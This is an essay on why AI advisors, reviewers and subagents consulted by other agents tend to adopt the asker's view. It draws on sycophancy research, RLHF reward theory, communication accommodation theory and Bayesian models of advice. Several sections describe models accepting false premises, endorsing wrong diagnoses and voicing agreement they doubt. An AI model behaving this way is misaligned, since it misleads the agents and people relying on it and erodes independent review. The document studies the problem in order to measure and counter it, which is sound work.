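# Accommodation Pressure and the Independence of AI Advisors Consulted by Other Agents

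## How AI agents consult one another

AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, increasingly ask other AI models for advice. An agent may ask a second model about an error it cannot explain, or ask it to review finished work. Developers add the second model mainly to get a judgement that does not share the first one's mistakes. But a request for advice usually reveals what the asker already thinks, and the second model may drift toward that view just because it has seen it. *Accommodation pressure* here means anything in a request or a relationship that makes this drift more likely without adding evidence. It is a descriptive label, not an established research term. *Independence* is the degree to which advice depends on the evidence rather than on the asker's stated view.

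The *asking agent* is the one that requests advice, a review or a piece of work. The *advisor* is the model that answers, whether it ranks above or below the asking agent.

### What an agent is and what it reads

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the text before it. To make an agent, a developer gives the model tools, such as a file search, a command line or a second model, and lets it run. Anthropic's engineering post *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *SemaClaw*. The model writes a thought about what to do next, takes an action with one of its tools, and receives an observation, which the software adds to everything the model has read so far. Then the model writes its next thought.

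A model's *context* is everything it has in front of it at a given moment: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the tool results, and the model's own earlier reasoning. In the transformer, the design behind current language models, every token in the context can attend to every other. *Context Engineering*, an online primer, concludes that any token in the context can influence every later prediction, so a single snippet or an ambiguous description may change the output.

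An advisor bases its reply on the whole request, including any opinion the asker states in it. A model can learn to discount that opinion, and good models often do, but this doesn't guarantee that the opinion has no effect. The only sure way to keep it from affecting the reply is to leave it out of the context.

### Three arrangements

Developers connect agents in several ways, and the arrangements differ a good deal in how much of the asking agent's opinion gets through.

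The most familiar arrangement has an *orchestrator*, an agent that splits a task, hands the parts to other agents, called *subagents*, and combines their results. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context. It gets its own system prompt, its tool definitions and the project's standing instructions, but none of the orchestrator's conversation or tool results. The orchestrator itself passes down only the text of its request and gets back only the subagent's final message. In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) formalize the same idea by defining an agent as a tuple (I, C, T, M) of instruction, context, tools and model. The orchestrator fills in all four, and the subagent works from I and C alone.

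The orchestrator ranks above the subagent in that it sets the task and decides what to do with the answer. It often runs on a larger model too, though this isn't required. The subagent learns the orchestrator's opinion only if the orchestrator writes it down. *Sequential subagents*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, recommends that a request name an objective, an output, the tools and the boundaries. Its sample objective, "Find the cause of the stale schedule PDF," gives the symptom and leaves the cause open. An orchestrator that already suspected a cause could instead write "confirm that the build file leaves out the renderer." The subagent would then start without hours of earlier history but still receive the one sentence that matters, the orchestrator's suspicion. Measuring how much such a sentence changes the result would take experiments on whole pipelines. Some subagents do not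 start with a fresh context. In Anthropic's software, a *fork* copies the whole conversation so far, including any opinions in it.

In a second arrangement, the agent doing the work, called the *executor*, keeps the task and consults an advisor along the way. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes this as an inversion of the usual pattern, because the smaller model runs the task and the larger one only gives guidance. In Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the executor chooses when to consult the advisor but does not write a question. The server sends the advisor the full transcript, including the text the executor has just produced. The advisor therefore reads the executor's theory and the steps that led to it, as well as the files and test results that might refute it.

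Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* requires the advisor to rank at or above the main model, or executor, in capability, and allows a model to advise a copy of itself. The executor still decides when to ask and what to do with the reply. The advisor doesn't always see the full transcript. Pydantic, which makes software for building agents, offers an advisor that receives only the executor's written question unless the developer chooses to forward the history. It is not obvious which design is safer. A question alone exposes the advisor to one sentence of the executor's opinion and perhaps no evidence against it, while a full transcript contains pages of both opinion and contrary evidence.

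The third arrangement is a review of finished work. The UT Austin slides describe two ways to get one. An agent can ask itself, in the same session, whether it missed anything, but its earlier choices are still in the context and "agreement is the easy continuation". Alternatively, a fresh model can review only the code change, without the builder's explanation. The slides are teaching material and report no measurements, but their reasoning is consistent with how context affects a model's output. The reviewer has no fixed rank relative to the builder. It may be the same model or a stronger one, and its authority depends on whether the developer lets a negative review stop the work.

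Even a fresh reviewer learns something of the builder's view, because finished work reflects the builder's diagnosis of the problem. A reviewer who receives a rewritten login routine will naturally ask whether the rewrite is correct, but the change itself gives no reason to ask whether the routine needed rewriting.

### A question about a cache

Suppose an agent is repairing an invoicing program that crashes with a message that a product has no price. The program keeps a cache, a store of recently fetched records, and the agent has noticed that many of the bad records came from it. The agent sends an advisor the log and asks, "Why is the cache causing this error?" The fault is in the script that imports the product list, which drops the price of any product whose name contains a comma. The cache only returns the records that the script has already damaged. The log shows the same crash on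 a morning when the cache was empty, so an advisor that reads both the log and the script has enough evidence to find the real cause.

The agent's question presupposes that the cache is at fault without asserting it. This conveys the belief less openly and perhaps more effectively, since anyone who answers the "why" directly has already accepted it. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) draws on pragmatics, the study of how people use and interpret language in context, to explain why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs.

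The natural way to judge a reply is to compare it with the *blind answer*, which is what the advisor would have written if it had seen the error and the log but not the agent's view. Here the blind answer might be, "The import script drops the price when a product name contains a comma. Correct the way it splits each line."

One possible reply to the actual question is, "Cache error traces to the import script. Comma in name, price dropped. Fix the split." This reply keeps the blind diagnosis but adopts the agent's clipped phrasing and label for the problem. This is *style convergence*, becoming more like the partner in wording, length or grammar. It is mostly harmless, although the borrowed phrase "cache error" could lead the agent to think the cache needs work too.

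Another reply accepts the premise: "The cache is holding outdated records. Clear it whenever the product list changes." This is *view convergence*, in which the stated answer moves toward the partner's. The advice is plausible, but it sends the agent to the wrong file. The agent will clear the cache, hit the crash again, and quite possibly ask a second question about the cache.

A better advisor rejects the premise and replies, "The cache is not the cause, because your log shows the same crash when it was empty. The import script drops prices when a name contains a comma. The cache code doesn't need to change." This reply also differs from the blind answer, which never mentioned the cache, because the advisor knew what the agent believed. This is *helpful adaptation*, which means fitting advice to the asker's knowledge, goals and constraints, or changing it because the asker supplied real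 evidence. A test that counted every difference from the blind answer as lost independence would give the best of these replies a lower score.

*Accommodation* in the general sense, adjusting how one communicates to suit the listener, occurs in the first and third replies and does little harm in either. An advisor can also be right to move toward the asker's view, provided it does so because of evidence. If the agent had added that the crashes stopped when it switched the cache off, the advisor should have taken the cache theory more seriously. That change would have been both view convergence and helpful adaptation.

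Real agents also give replies that fall between accepting and rejecting. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) gave coding agents a plausible but wrong explanation, written by a model, of the software bug they were repairing. Some agents adopted the false diagnosis, and one changed a function that did not need changing even though the code in front of it contradicted the explanation. Others resisted, and a middle group never repeated the false diagnosis but spent their effort inspecting the part of the program it pointed to. In the cache example, an advisor in this middle group would suggest five checks, four of them on the cache. A grader who looked only for stated agreement would miss this influence.

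Fairly strong models often fail to challenge false premises in questions. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models on about 13,000 claims from health, science and general knowledge, wording each at five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims on average, and 37 to 70% at the strongest level. Some of these failures occur because the model doesn't know the claim is false, and at the top levels the user has asked for a supporting article, so a model that writes one may just be following instructions. It is more telling that agreement rose with the strength of the wording whether the claim was true or false. The models date from December 2025 at the latest, and newer ones may well do better.

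The same team read 240 replies from two of the models, each supporting a false claim. In 57% of these replies, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. An agent that asks for advice and receives only the final message would not see that uncertainty.

An advisor need not challenge every premise, because most questions rest on true ones. An agent that blames the cache for a problem, for example, is presumably right fairly often. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that systems built to check presuppositions did worse on ordinary questions when their fact-checking was weak, because they rejected whatever they could not prove.

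### Sycophancy, conformity and training on approval

Researchers have two established terms for agreement that goes beyond the evidence. *Sycophancy* is a model's agreement with the person or agent it serves at the expense of accuracy, as when a subagent confirms its orchestrator's hunch. *Conformity* is a model's move toward the answer given by peers or a majority, as when a reviewer drops an objection after reading four favourable reviews. Deference to a cited authority is separate from both. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) finds, according to its subtitle, that source deference and user agreement "are not interchangeable". The distinctions matter because a remedy for one may not affect the others.

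Accepting the premise of the cache question counts as sycophancy even though the agent stated no opinion. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) includes the acceptance of flawed premises, and it treats a belief as present in the prompt even when only the question's framing implies it. It excludes errors the model would have made without such a signal, so an advisor whose blind answer also blames the cache is mistaken but not sycophantic.

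Part of the explanation is how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second network, called a reward model, to predict those preferences as a score, and then adjusts the language model to produce replies that score well. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, the reward model will give such replies higher scores. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that in 2024 Sharma and colleagues found that raters in Anthropic's preference data were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was excessively flattering.

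Shapira and colleagues work out when such a preference makes a model more sycophantic. Write π₀(y | x) for the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x before this training, and r(x, y) for the reward. In the idealised case, training reweights each reply by its reward:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

where β is the strength of the optimisation. Agreement with the user's false belief then rises exactly when agreeing replies, among those the original model would produce, have a higher average weight exp(β · r) than correcting replies. For small β this reduces to a comparison of average rewards. The size of the shift also scales with p(1 − p), where p is the original model's chance of agreeing. A model that is nearly certain of the right answer has p close to zero and hardly moves, so training of this kind should do most harm where the model was already wavering.

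To see how common the condition is, the team took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the team sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, taking more samples increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. So approval training pushes toward agreement on a large minority of questions and away from it on the others.

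The raters were people judging replies to people. Whether the habit carries over to requests from other agents is an empirical question. The derivation gives no reason to expect such requests to be exempt, since it depends only on whether a reply endorses the belief in the prompt, not on who wrote the prompt.

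## What communication accommodation theory says and what it predicts for advisors

Shapira and colleagues' account of training leaves out who is asking. Among people this matters a great deal, and the most developed theory of it is communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles began to build in 1973. The theory explains when and why people accommodate, and how their listeners react. Because it is about human motives and mostly about conversational style, applying it to AI advisors needs a separate argument. But it distinguishes kinds of adjustment that look alike from the outside, and it is fairly specific about which listeners people adjust to most.

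### Convergence, divergence and maintenance

When Giles published "Accent mobility" in 1973, the prevailing view in sociolinguistics and psychology was that changes in a person's speech from one listener to the next were noise, according to *Language, Communication, and Intergroup Relations*, a volume in Giles's honour. Giles set out to explain those changes. The theory at first covered only speech, but in 1987 Giles and colleagues extended it to other communicative behaviour and renamed it communication accommodation theory.

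In the theory, convergence extends well beyond wording and grammar. *Communication, context, and consequence* (Giles, Coupland and Coupland, 1991) lists studies that found it in utterance length, speech rate, pauses, gestures and many other features. One study found that a travel agent's pronunciation shifted toward that of each client, across a wide range of social backgrounds. Another found that John Dean, testifying in the Watergate hearings, matched the formality of his vocabulary to that of whichever senator was questioning him.

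Divergence means accentuating the differences between oneself and one's partner. In a Welsh language laboratory, a very English-sounding speaker asked learners why they bothered with "a dying language with a dismal future", and they answered in broader Welsh accents. Maintenance means speaking as one usually does, whatever the partner does. When a woman in Montreal asked bilingual pedestrians in French for directions, nearly half of the English speakers replied in English.

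A speaker can do several of these at once. Giles and colleagues mention French Canadian shoppers who asked English-speaking shop assistants, in fluent English, for a French-speaking one. The shoppers converged by speaking English while distancing themselves through the request. An AI advisor similarly matches the asking agent's style while keeping its distance in content when it names the import script in that agent's clipped phrasing.

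### Why people adjust

The theory started from the desire for approval. People tend to like those who resemble them, so a speaker who wants to be liked has a reason to sound more like the listener. According to Gallois, Ogay and Giles (2005) in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, the early version held roughly that people converge when they want the listener's approval and expect to gain more than they lose by converging. The 1991 chapter lists circumstances that should strengthen this desire, including the listener's high status and the chance of meeting again.

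People also adjust their speech to be understood. They usually converge, since two people who share a language or a pace follow each other more easily, but sometimes they diverge. Therapists talk less so that their patients will talk more, and some non-native speakers exaggerate their accent so that listeners attribute any mistakes to unfamiliarity.

People use divergence and maintenance mostly to express their identity. The Welsh learners did not want to be liked by the man insulting their language, and a stronger accent marked them as members of a group they valued.

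These motives can conflict. Gallois and colleagues propose that a speaker who feels a strong need to belong will accommodate even when doing so makes them harder to understand. An advisor under accommodation pressure is in a similar position, except that it gives up accuracy instead of clarity. Applying the theory to accuracy extends it, because the theory is about how people manage conversations and relationships and mostly leaves out whether what they tell each other is true.

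### What the speaker does, intends and seems to do

Similar behaviour can come from different intentions. Thakerar, Giles and Cheshire showed this in 1982 with pairs of people of unequal status. The higher-status speakers slowed down and made their accents less standard, while the lower-status speakers sped up and made theirs more standard. Their measured speech diverged, yet both believed they were converging, because each was aiming at a stereotype of how the other group talks.

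The theory therefore distinguishes what speakers measurably do, what they intend, and what the people in the conversation perceive. Giles (2016), in *Accommodative Strategies as Core of the Theory*, gives the example of a job interviewee who wants to get on with her interviewer. In that setting, she accommodates by speaking differently from the interviewer, answering directive questions in a more tempered and cooperative style. Mockery is the reverse, because a mimic sounds like the victim but means to create distance.

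Word counts alone can therefore mislead anyone studying AI advisors. By that measure, the mocking mimic would seem accommodating and the interviewee aloof. An advisor might likewise share no phrases with the asking agent and still have adopted its entire diagnosis.

Perception matters most for the theory's ideas of overaccommodation and underaccommodation. Giles (2016), in *The "Dark Side" of CAT*, defines overaccommodation as behaviour that the listener perceives as going beyond what the conversation needs, and underaccommodation as behaviour perceived as falling short. The standard example is elderspeak, the loud, slow, simplified talk that some younger people use with older ones. Caporael and colleagues found that some nurses used baby talk with groups of older residents whatever the residents' actual abilities. Residents who could look after themselves found it demeaning, while some of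 the frailer ones found it nurturing and liked it. Researchers observed the habit even among home-care assistants whose training had expressly forbidden it.

The same sentence can be too much for one listener and right for another. Fowler, Gasiorek and Giles (2025), in *Communication accommodation theory in quantitative research*, conclude that no behaviour is overaccommodative in itself. This is a problem for research on AI advisors, because it is unclear what it would mean for an asking agent to perceive that it is being patronised. A more practical standard is whether the asking agent can use the reply. An advisor overaccommodates if it explains what a cache is to the agent that wrote the cache code, which fills that agent's context with text it doesn't need. Writing "fix the split" to an agent that has never opened the import script is underaccommodation.

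### Adjusting to what the listener can understand

In 1988 Coupland, Coupland, Giles and Henwood, who were studying talk between generations, argued that speakers accommodate in ways other than making their speech more similar or less similar to the listener's. They added strategies that respond to the listener's needs, regardless of how the listener speaks.

The most important of these for advice is *interpretability*, in which the speaker attends to how well the listener can follow. The speaker might choose simpler words, stress the key ones, or ask questions to check understanding. None of this requires imitation, and doing it well may require sounding quite unlike the listener.

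Interpretability is the theory's nearest equivalent to helpful adaptation. Suppose a small model that has been editing a single file and an orchestrator deciding where to send its subagents both ask about the crashing invoices. The small model needs the name of the import script, the faulty line and the change to make. The orchestrator needs to know that the fault is in the import and that work on the cache can stop. The two replies might not share a sentence, but they give the same diagnosis, and neither depends on what its reader believed beforehand.

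Fowler and colleagues count two more strategies as central. In *discourse management*, the speaker attends to the listener's conversational needs, for instance by choosing relevant topics. In *interpersonal control*, the speaker manages roles and power, and may leave a decision to the listener or take it away. An advisor does something similar when it chooses between "you could check the import script" and "stop and fix the import script". Other versions of the theory add expressing emotion, such as reassurance.

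One behaviour can serve several of these strategies, which makes an advisor's reply hard to interpret. Fowler and colleagues point out that a speaker who keeps to a certain topic may be trying to stay within what the listener understands, to interest the listener, or to stop the listener from raising something else. Likewise, an advisor that discusses the cache at length before it mentions the import script may be starting from what the asking agent knows or softening a disagreement. A single reply isn't enough to tell which, so an experimenter would have to vary what the asking agent knows separately from what it believes and see which of the two changes the reply.

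Interpretability is only one part of helpful adaptation; the other is changing the advice in response to real evidence. A measure of convergence couldn't distinguish such a change from flattery. Telling them apart requires an account of how much weight the asking agent's report deserves as evidence, which communication accommodation theory doesn't provide.

### Four predictions for an advisor

Gallois and Giles warned in 1998 that the theory had become too complex to test as a whole, and advised researchers to build smaller theories for particular settings. The four predictions here, about rank, approval, group and role, form such a theory for AI advisors. They apply to both style and stated views, and each concerns a difference in how far the advisor's reply moves from its blind answer. The movement may be partial. Someone who speaks 50 words a minute may speed up to 75 with a partner who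 speaks 100, and an advisor whose blind estimate is ten days may say seven to an asking agent that expects four.

It also suggests a simple test of this. If people adjust to what they believe about their partner, as the pairs of unequal status did, an experimenter can keep the wording of a request fixed and change only the description of the sender.

The theory predicts that an advisor will converge more toward an asking agent that ranks above it, much as foremen in a Quebec study converged more to managers than to workers. A subagent answering its orchestrator should therefore converge more than a strong model advising a weaker executor. But in the human studies, rank often means power over something the speaker wants. Salespeople in Taiwan converged to customers more than customers did to them, presumably because the customers had the money. An executor resembles a customer because it decides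 when to ask and whether to follow the advice, even if the advisor is the more capable model. Experimenters therefore have to specify whether they are varying capability or power.

If the advisor moved equally toward senior and junior askers, or more toward juniors, that would count against the prediction. Moving more toward seniors would support it only if the advisor knew that both askers had seen the same evidence. Otherwise the advisor might reasonably assume that the senior agent was better informed.

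**Approval.** An advisor should converge more when the asking agent's approval has consequences for it, for example when that agent scores the reply or can take its next question to a different model. If the advisor converges just as much when an independent test will score the reply, the prediction fails. The early form of the theory, in which speakers weigh the costs and rewards of converging, allows a more specific prediction. When the advisor's context makes clear that a test will expose a wrong fix, the advisor has more to lose by agreeing, so it should converge less on a wrong view. If it didn't, the approval-seeking the theory describes would be a poor explanation.

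**Group.** In experiments by Welkowitz and colleagues, people who believed they were similar to their partners matched them more closely in loudness and length of pauses. The nearest equivalent for a model is probably an asking agent from the same developer or model family. The theory predicts that an advisor will move further toward a request when it is labelled as coming from the advisor's own family than when the same request is labelled otherwise. Finding no difference would count against the theory. Two copies of one model will often agree anyway because they make the same mistakes, so only movement away from the blind answer is relevant.

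This prediction can conflict with the one about rank. Puerto Ricans in New York adopted the dialect of Black New Yorkers far more often than Black New Yorkers adopted theirs, at a time when both groups saw the Black community as having more power and prestige. An advisor from a weak model family might similarly follow a strong model from another family more than one from its own, so a fair test would use families of about equal standing.

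**Role.** The theory predicts that an advisor will converge less when its role gives it a separate identity, such as auditor or security reviewer. The human evidence suggests that a title alone may have little effect. In a Belgian experiment, a French-speaking Walloon asked Flemish students questions in English, including a threatening one. Some students switched to Flemish in reply, but only when the investigator had emphasised group membership and they knew from the start that the speaker was hostile to Flemish aims. Even then, only half switched. In a follow-up in which the speaker asked the threatening question in French, nearly all the students switched. So the theory would predict a stronger effect when the request itself emphasises the division between builder and reviewer.

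The prediction fails if a reviewer moves toward the builder's view as far as a general assistant does. At least for views, it also fails if the reviewer sounds sterner but reaches the same verdict. The task instructions must be identical in both conditions, because developers usually tell reviewers to look for faults, and following that instruction has nothing to do with identity. Divergence is also different from independence, since if an auditor rejects sound work because the builder approved of it, the builder's view still determines its answer.

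The theory has so many qualifications that it can explain almost any result afterwards, which weakens all four predictions. If subagents wrote quite differently from their orchestrators, for example, a defender could say that unequal roles require complementary styles, as with the job interviewee. Anyone who tests the predictions should therefore state beforehand which features of the reply they expect to change, and in which direction.

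### Whether the theory transfers

Communication accommodation theory describes how people talk and may not explain what they believe. The 1991 chapter does include opinions in its table of things on which speakers converge, along with jokes and expressions of solidarity. But people can voice an opinion without holding it, and the same may be true of an advisor. The asking agent is worse off either way, since it receives only the stated advice, but the remedy differs. If the advisor would still give the right diagnosis in private, a developer could ask for it there. This wouldn't help if the request had actually persuaded the advisor.

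Experiments on the theory mostly measure whether listeners like a speaker, feel understood or comply with a request, none of which shows whether advice is good. According to Giles, convergence, or adopting the listener's style, also makes speakers seem more competent and credible. If agents that ask for advice react as people do, an advisor that copies their style could make bad advice more convincing.

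Researchers who study language models differ over whether to treat matching someone's style and adopting their beliefs as the same thing. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) counts both unconscious mirroring of conversational style and downplaying disagreement as subtle forms of sycophancy among people. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) separates tone and rapport from the adoption of beliefs, and argues that without separate measurements nobody can tell appropriate personalisation from excessive accommodation. Separating them is clearly better for advisors, because a single combined score would penalise a reply for using language the asking agent could follow, even if the reply disagreed with that agent.

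The more serious objection is that the theory treats communication as motivated, as Gallois and colleagues state, and it isn't obvious that a model wants approval or has a group identity to protect. Du, Lyu and colleagues (2025), who are communication researchers, make this argument in *Alignment Without Understanding*. They argue that human sycophants pursue their own interests within a known hierarchy, whereas AI systems have no intentions or social position of their own and agree because of their training data and what developers optimise. They start from the concepts of flattery, ingratiation and face (the image of oneself that one wants others to respect), and divide AI sycophancy by whether the user's assertions concern facts, evaluations or feelings.

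Some of the contrasts Du and colleagues draw are weaker when both parties are models. They describe exchanges between people and AI as having no defined status, but a system prompt can specify a subagent's role and whom it answers to. They also describe sycophancy as one-way, with the AI deferring to the person. When the asking agent is also a model, it may defer to its advisor in turn, so that each endorses what it takes to be the other's view.

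Two things could substitute for the missing motives. The first is training on human approval, which can make agreeable replies more likely without any present wish to be liked. Raters may also favour overaccommodation. Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, cite an experiment in which people judged robots that overaccommodated more favourably than robots that underaccommodated. However, such training might produce a general habit of agreeing, and the predictions require agreement that varies with the asker. The second substitute, learning from human text, could produce this variation. People defer to superiors and side with their own group, and a model trained on their writing could reproduce those patterns without sharing the motives behind them.

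Motives may not be essential to the human theory either. Giles accepts that people often adjust automatically and without awareness, and the 1991 chapter acknowledges that practical goals explain some convergence better than the desire for approval does. For example, local people in Thailand's tourist trade learn visitors' languages because their income depends on it.

A simpler explanation for convergence is that a model tends to repeat or continue whatever is in its context. An advisor would then converge toward every sender, regardless of the sender's rank, power over the advisor or model family. If identical requests move an advisor equally far however the sender is described, copying is the better explanation and the social theory adds little. If the description changes how far the advisor moves, the model has learned something about whom to agree with, although that wouldn't show that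 it wants anyone's approval. Giles and Gardikiotis leave the question of whether machines accommodate to one another to future research.

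## Models of advice: when agreement carries information

Communication accommodation theory predicts when an advisor will move toward the asking agent's view. Elementary probability measures what the asking agent loses when this happens, which the theory doesn't. Agreement is informative only to the extent that the advisor would have disagreed if the asking agent had been wrong. If an advisor always agrees, the asking agent could have predicted its reply and learns nothing from it.

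### A worked example

Suppose an agent asks an advisor a yes-or-no question, such as whether the cache is causing a crash, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The agent's view is right 70% of the time and the advisor's blind answer is right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the advisor is equally likely to be wrong whether the agent is right or wrong.

Both are then right in 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% of cases and both wrong in 0.30 × 0.20 = 6%. The advisor alone is right in 24%, and the agent alone in 14%. If neither influences the other, they agree in 62% of cases and differ in 38%.

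Now let the advisor give way with probability a whenever its blind answer differs from the agent's view. This spoils some of the 24% and repairs some of the 14%, so the accuracy of the advisor's report is

0.56 + 0.24(1 − a) + 0.14a = 0.80 − 0.10a

The report matches the agent's view in the original 62% of cases and in a share a of the other 38%. The probability that a matching report is right is therefore

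(0.56 + 0.14a) / (0.62 + 0.38a)

| Chance of giving way (a) | Report is right | Report agrees with the agent | Agreement is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 62% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 81% | 78% |
| 1 | 70% | 100% | 70% |

An advisor that gives way half the time loses only five points of accuracy, which a developer who scores final answers might not notice. But the share of its agreements that are wrong more than doubles, from about 10% to 22%. The advisor also objects less often, but when its report still differs from the agent's view, the report is right 63% of the time (24 out of 38), whatever the value of a.

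Bayes' rule shows where the agent's confidence goes wrong. Agreement should multiply the agent's odds of being right by

(0.8 + 0.2a) / (0.2 + 0.8a)

which is 4 when a = 0, 1.5 when a = 0.5 and 1 when a = 1. The agent starts with odds of 7 to 3. If it takes the advisor's agreement at face value, it multiplies them by 4 and ends up about 90% sure. With an advisor that always gives way, it should have stayed at 70%. It has counted its own view twice, once as its own and once when the advisor repeated it.

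Revision rates can also mislead. In this example, the share of initially wrong answers that become right (the beneficial revision rate) is 0.70a, while the share of initially right answers that become wrong (the harmful revision rate) is only 0.30a. Giving way still makes the advisor less accurate, because the advisor starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

### When the asking agent knows more

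If the agent is right 80% of the time and the advisor 70%, the accuracy of the advisor's report becomes 0.70 + 0.10a, so deferring improves it. But full deference only raises it to 80%, which is how accurate the agent was before it asked. An advisor that kept its own answer would be more useful, though less accurate. Its agreement would raise the agent's confidence to 90%, and its disagreement would lower it to 63%. The agent should keep its answer in either case, but at 63% it has a good reason to run another test first.

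Treating a as fixed is also crude, since Shapira and colleagues' derivation implies that approval training shifts a model most where it was already uncertain. Suppose the advisor is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 65% on the rest, while the agent is right 70% of the time on both. If the advisor defers only on the harder half, its overall accuracy rises from 80% to 82.5%, but the share of agreed answers that are correct falls from 90% to 81%. A developer might reasonably accept this to get the best single answer, but not if the advisor is meant to check the agent.

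The agent's opinion is weak evidence. An advisor that knows the agent's 70% record, and whose own evidence favours the other answer by 4 to 1, should keep its answer but lower its confidence to 63%. If the agent then passes on a test result that the advisor hadn't seen, and the result favours the cache by 9 to 1, the odds become 9 to 4 for the cache and the advisor should change its answer. The advisor is updating on evidence rather than giving way, but the agent had already counted the test result, so it shouldn't treat the advisor's agreement as fresh confirmation. The advisor can prevent this double counting by saying what it would have concluded without the result.

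### Rewarding agreement with a superior

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) offers an explanation of why a worker would defer to a boss in firms that judge workers by subjective evaluation. *Why Yes Men*, a blog post about the paper, describes the basic case. A boss needs to estimate some number. A worker can estimate it too, more accurately the harder he works, and the boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can only reward him for coming close to her estimate.

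This works as long as the worker knows nothing about her opinion. Both estimates scatter around the truth, so his best guess at her estimate is his own honest estimate of the number, and more work improves it. Problems arise when he can find out her opinion.

Suppose a worker is estimating how many days a repair will take. His own estimate is 10 days, with an error variance of 1. He hears a rumour that his boss expects 2 days. Her estimate has an error variance of 2, and the rumour adds a further variance of 1. To estimate the repair time, he should give the rumour a weight of one quarter, which gives 8 days. To predict what she will reward, he should give it a weight of three quarters, which gives 4 days. Moving from 10 to 8 is honest updating, and going on to 4 is the yes-man's distortion. If she announces her estimate outright, he can repeat it and has no reason to investigate.

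In Prendergast's model, the firm causes the distortion by using incentive pay to induce effort, so it may do better to give up that pay and keep the worker honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that an optimally designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. If so, the distortion results from a crude incentive scheme and isn't inevitable.

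The raters in approval training resemble Prendergast's boss, since they often score a reply without knowing the right answer. His model fits much less well when a test suite decides the score, because then someone learns whether the answer was right. *Why Yes Men* objects that real bosses surrounded by yes-men usually make their opinions plain, which in the model destroys a subordinate's incentive to investigate. The post suggests that bosses may do this because their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Agents that ask for advice probably reveal their views simply because it's hard to describe a problem without hinting at a diagnosis.

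Hiding the superior's view also has drawbacks. In de Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013), *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*, the worker gains when the final estimate is close to the truth, so he has no reason to flatter the manager. She may still conceal what she knows, because he may put in less effort if he has her information, but sharing it saves him from rediscovering it. If she shares it, he includes it in his report and she adopts the report as it stands. If she conceals it, she combines the two estimates herself. Either way, each piece of information counts once. An agent that states its view and then adds the advisor's agreement to its own confidence counts its own information twice.

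### Evidence chosen to fit a belief

Advisors also supply examples and reasons, which can mislead even when they are all true. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a person who has seen some data d₀ and holds each hypothesis h with probability p(h | d₀). The person picks a hypothesis h* according to those probabilities and tells it to a chatbot. An impartial chatbot replies with data from the true process, and over many rounds the person's beliefs settle on the hypothesis that fits that process best.

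A sycophantic chatbot instead replies with data d₁ drawn from p(d | h*), the data one would expect if h* were true. The person takes d₁ for independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule. Averaged over the hypotheses the person might have named and the data each would have produced, the result is

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

On average, the chatbot's replies have exactly the distribution the person expected, so the average belief doesn't change. But each person keeps receiving data that fit h*, the hypothesis they named, and grows more certain of it. If 70% of people start by naming the true hypothesis, in the long run about 70% become nearly certain of the truth and about 30% become nearly certain of something false. Confidence rises while accuracy stays at 70%, as with the advisor that always gives way.

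Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a chatbot running GPT-5.1. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds they stated a hypothesis and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and between rounds the chatbot gave them a new sequence. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might get 8-10-12 in the confirming condition and 2-8-14 in the disconfirming one. Other participants got random even numbers, a chatbot instructed to be enthusiastic, or the model's default behaviour.

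Of the participants given random sequences, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 14.1% with disconfirming sequences, 11.8% with the enthusiastic chatbot, 8.4% with confirming sequences and 5.9% with the default model. Average confidence rose by 9.5 points with confirming sequences and 5.4 with the default model. It fell by 20.6 points with disconfirming sequences and 56.8 with random ones, which was mostly appropriate, since most of those participants hadn't found the rule.

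The evidence is stronger for confidence than for discovery. The planned comparison found no statistically significant difference in discovery between confirming and disconfirming sequences, and the large gap between the default model and random sequences came from an exploratory analysis. In addition, 16.1% of people in the random condition dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming condition. Still, it's striking that sequences chosen without regard to the participant's guess did better than sequences chosen to contradict it.

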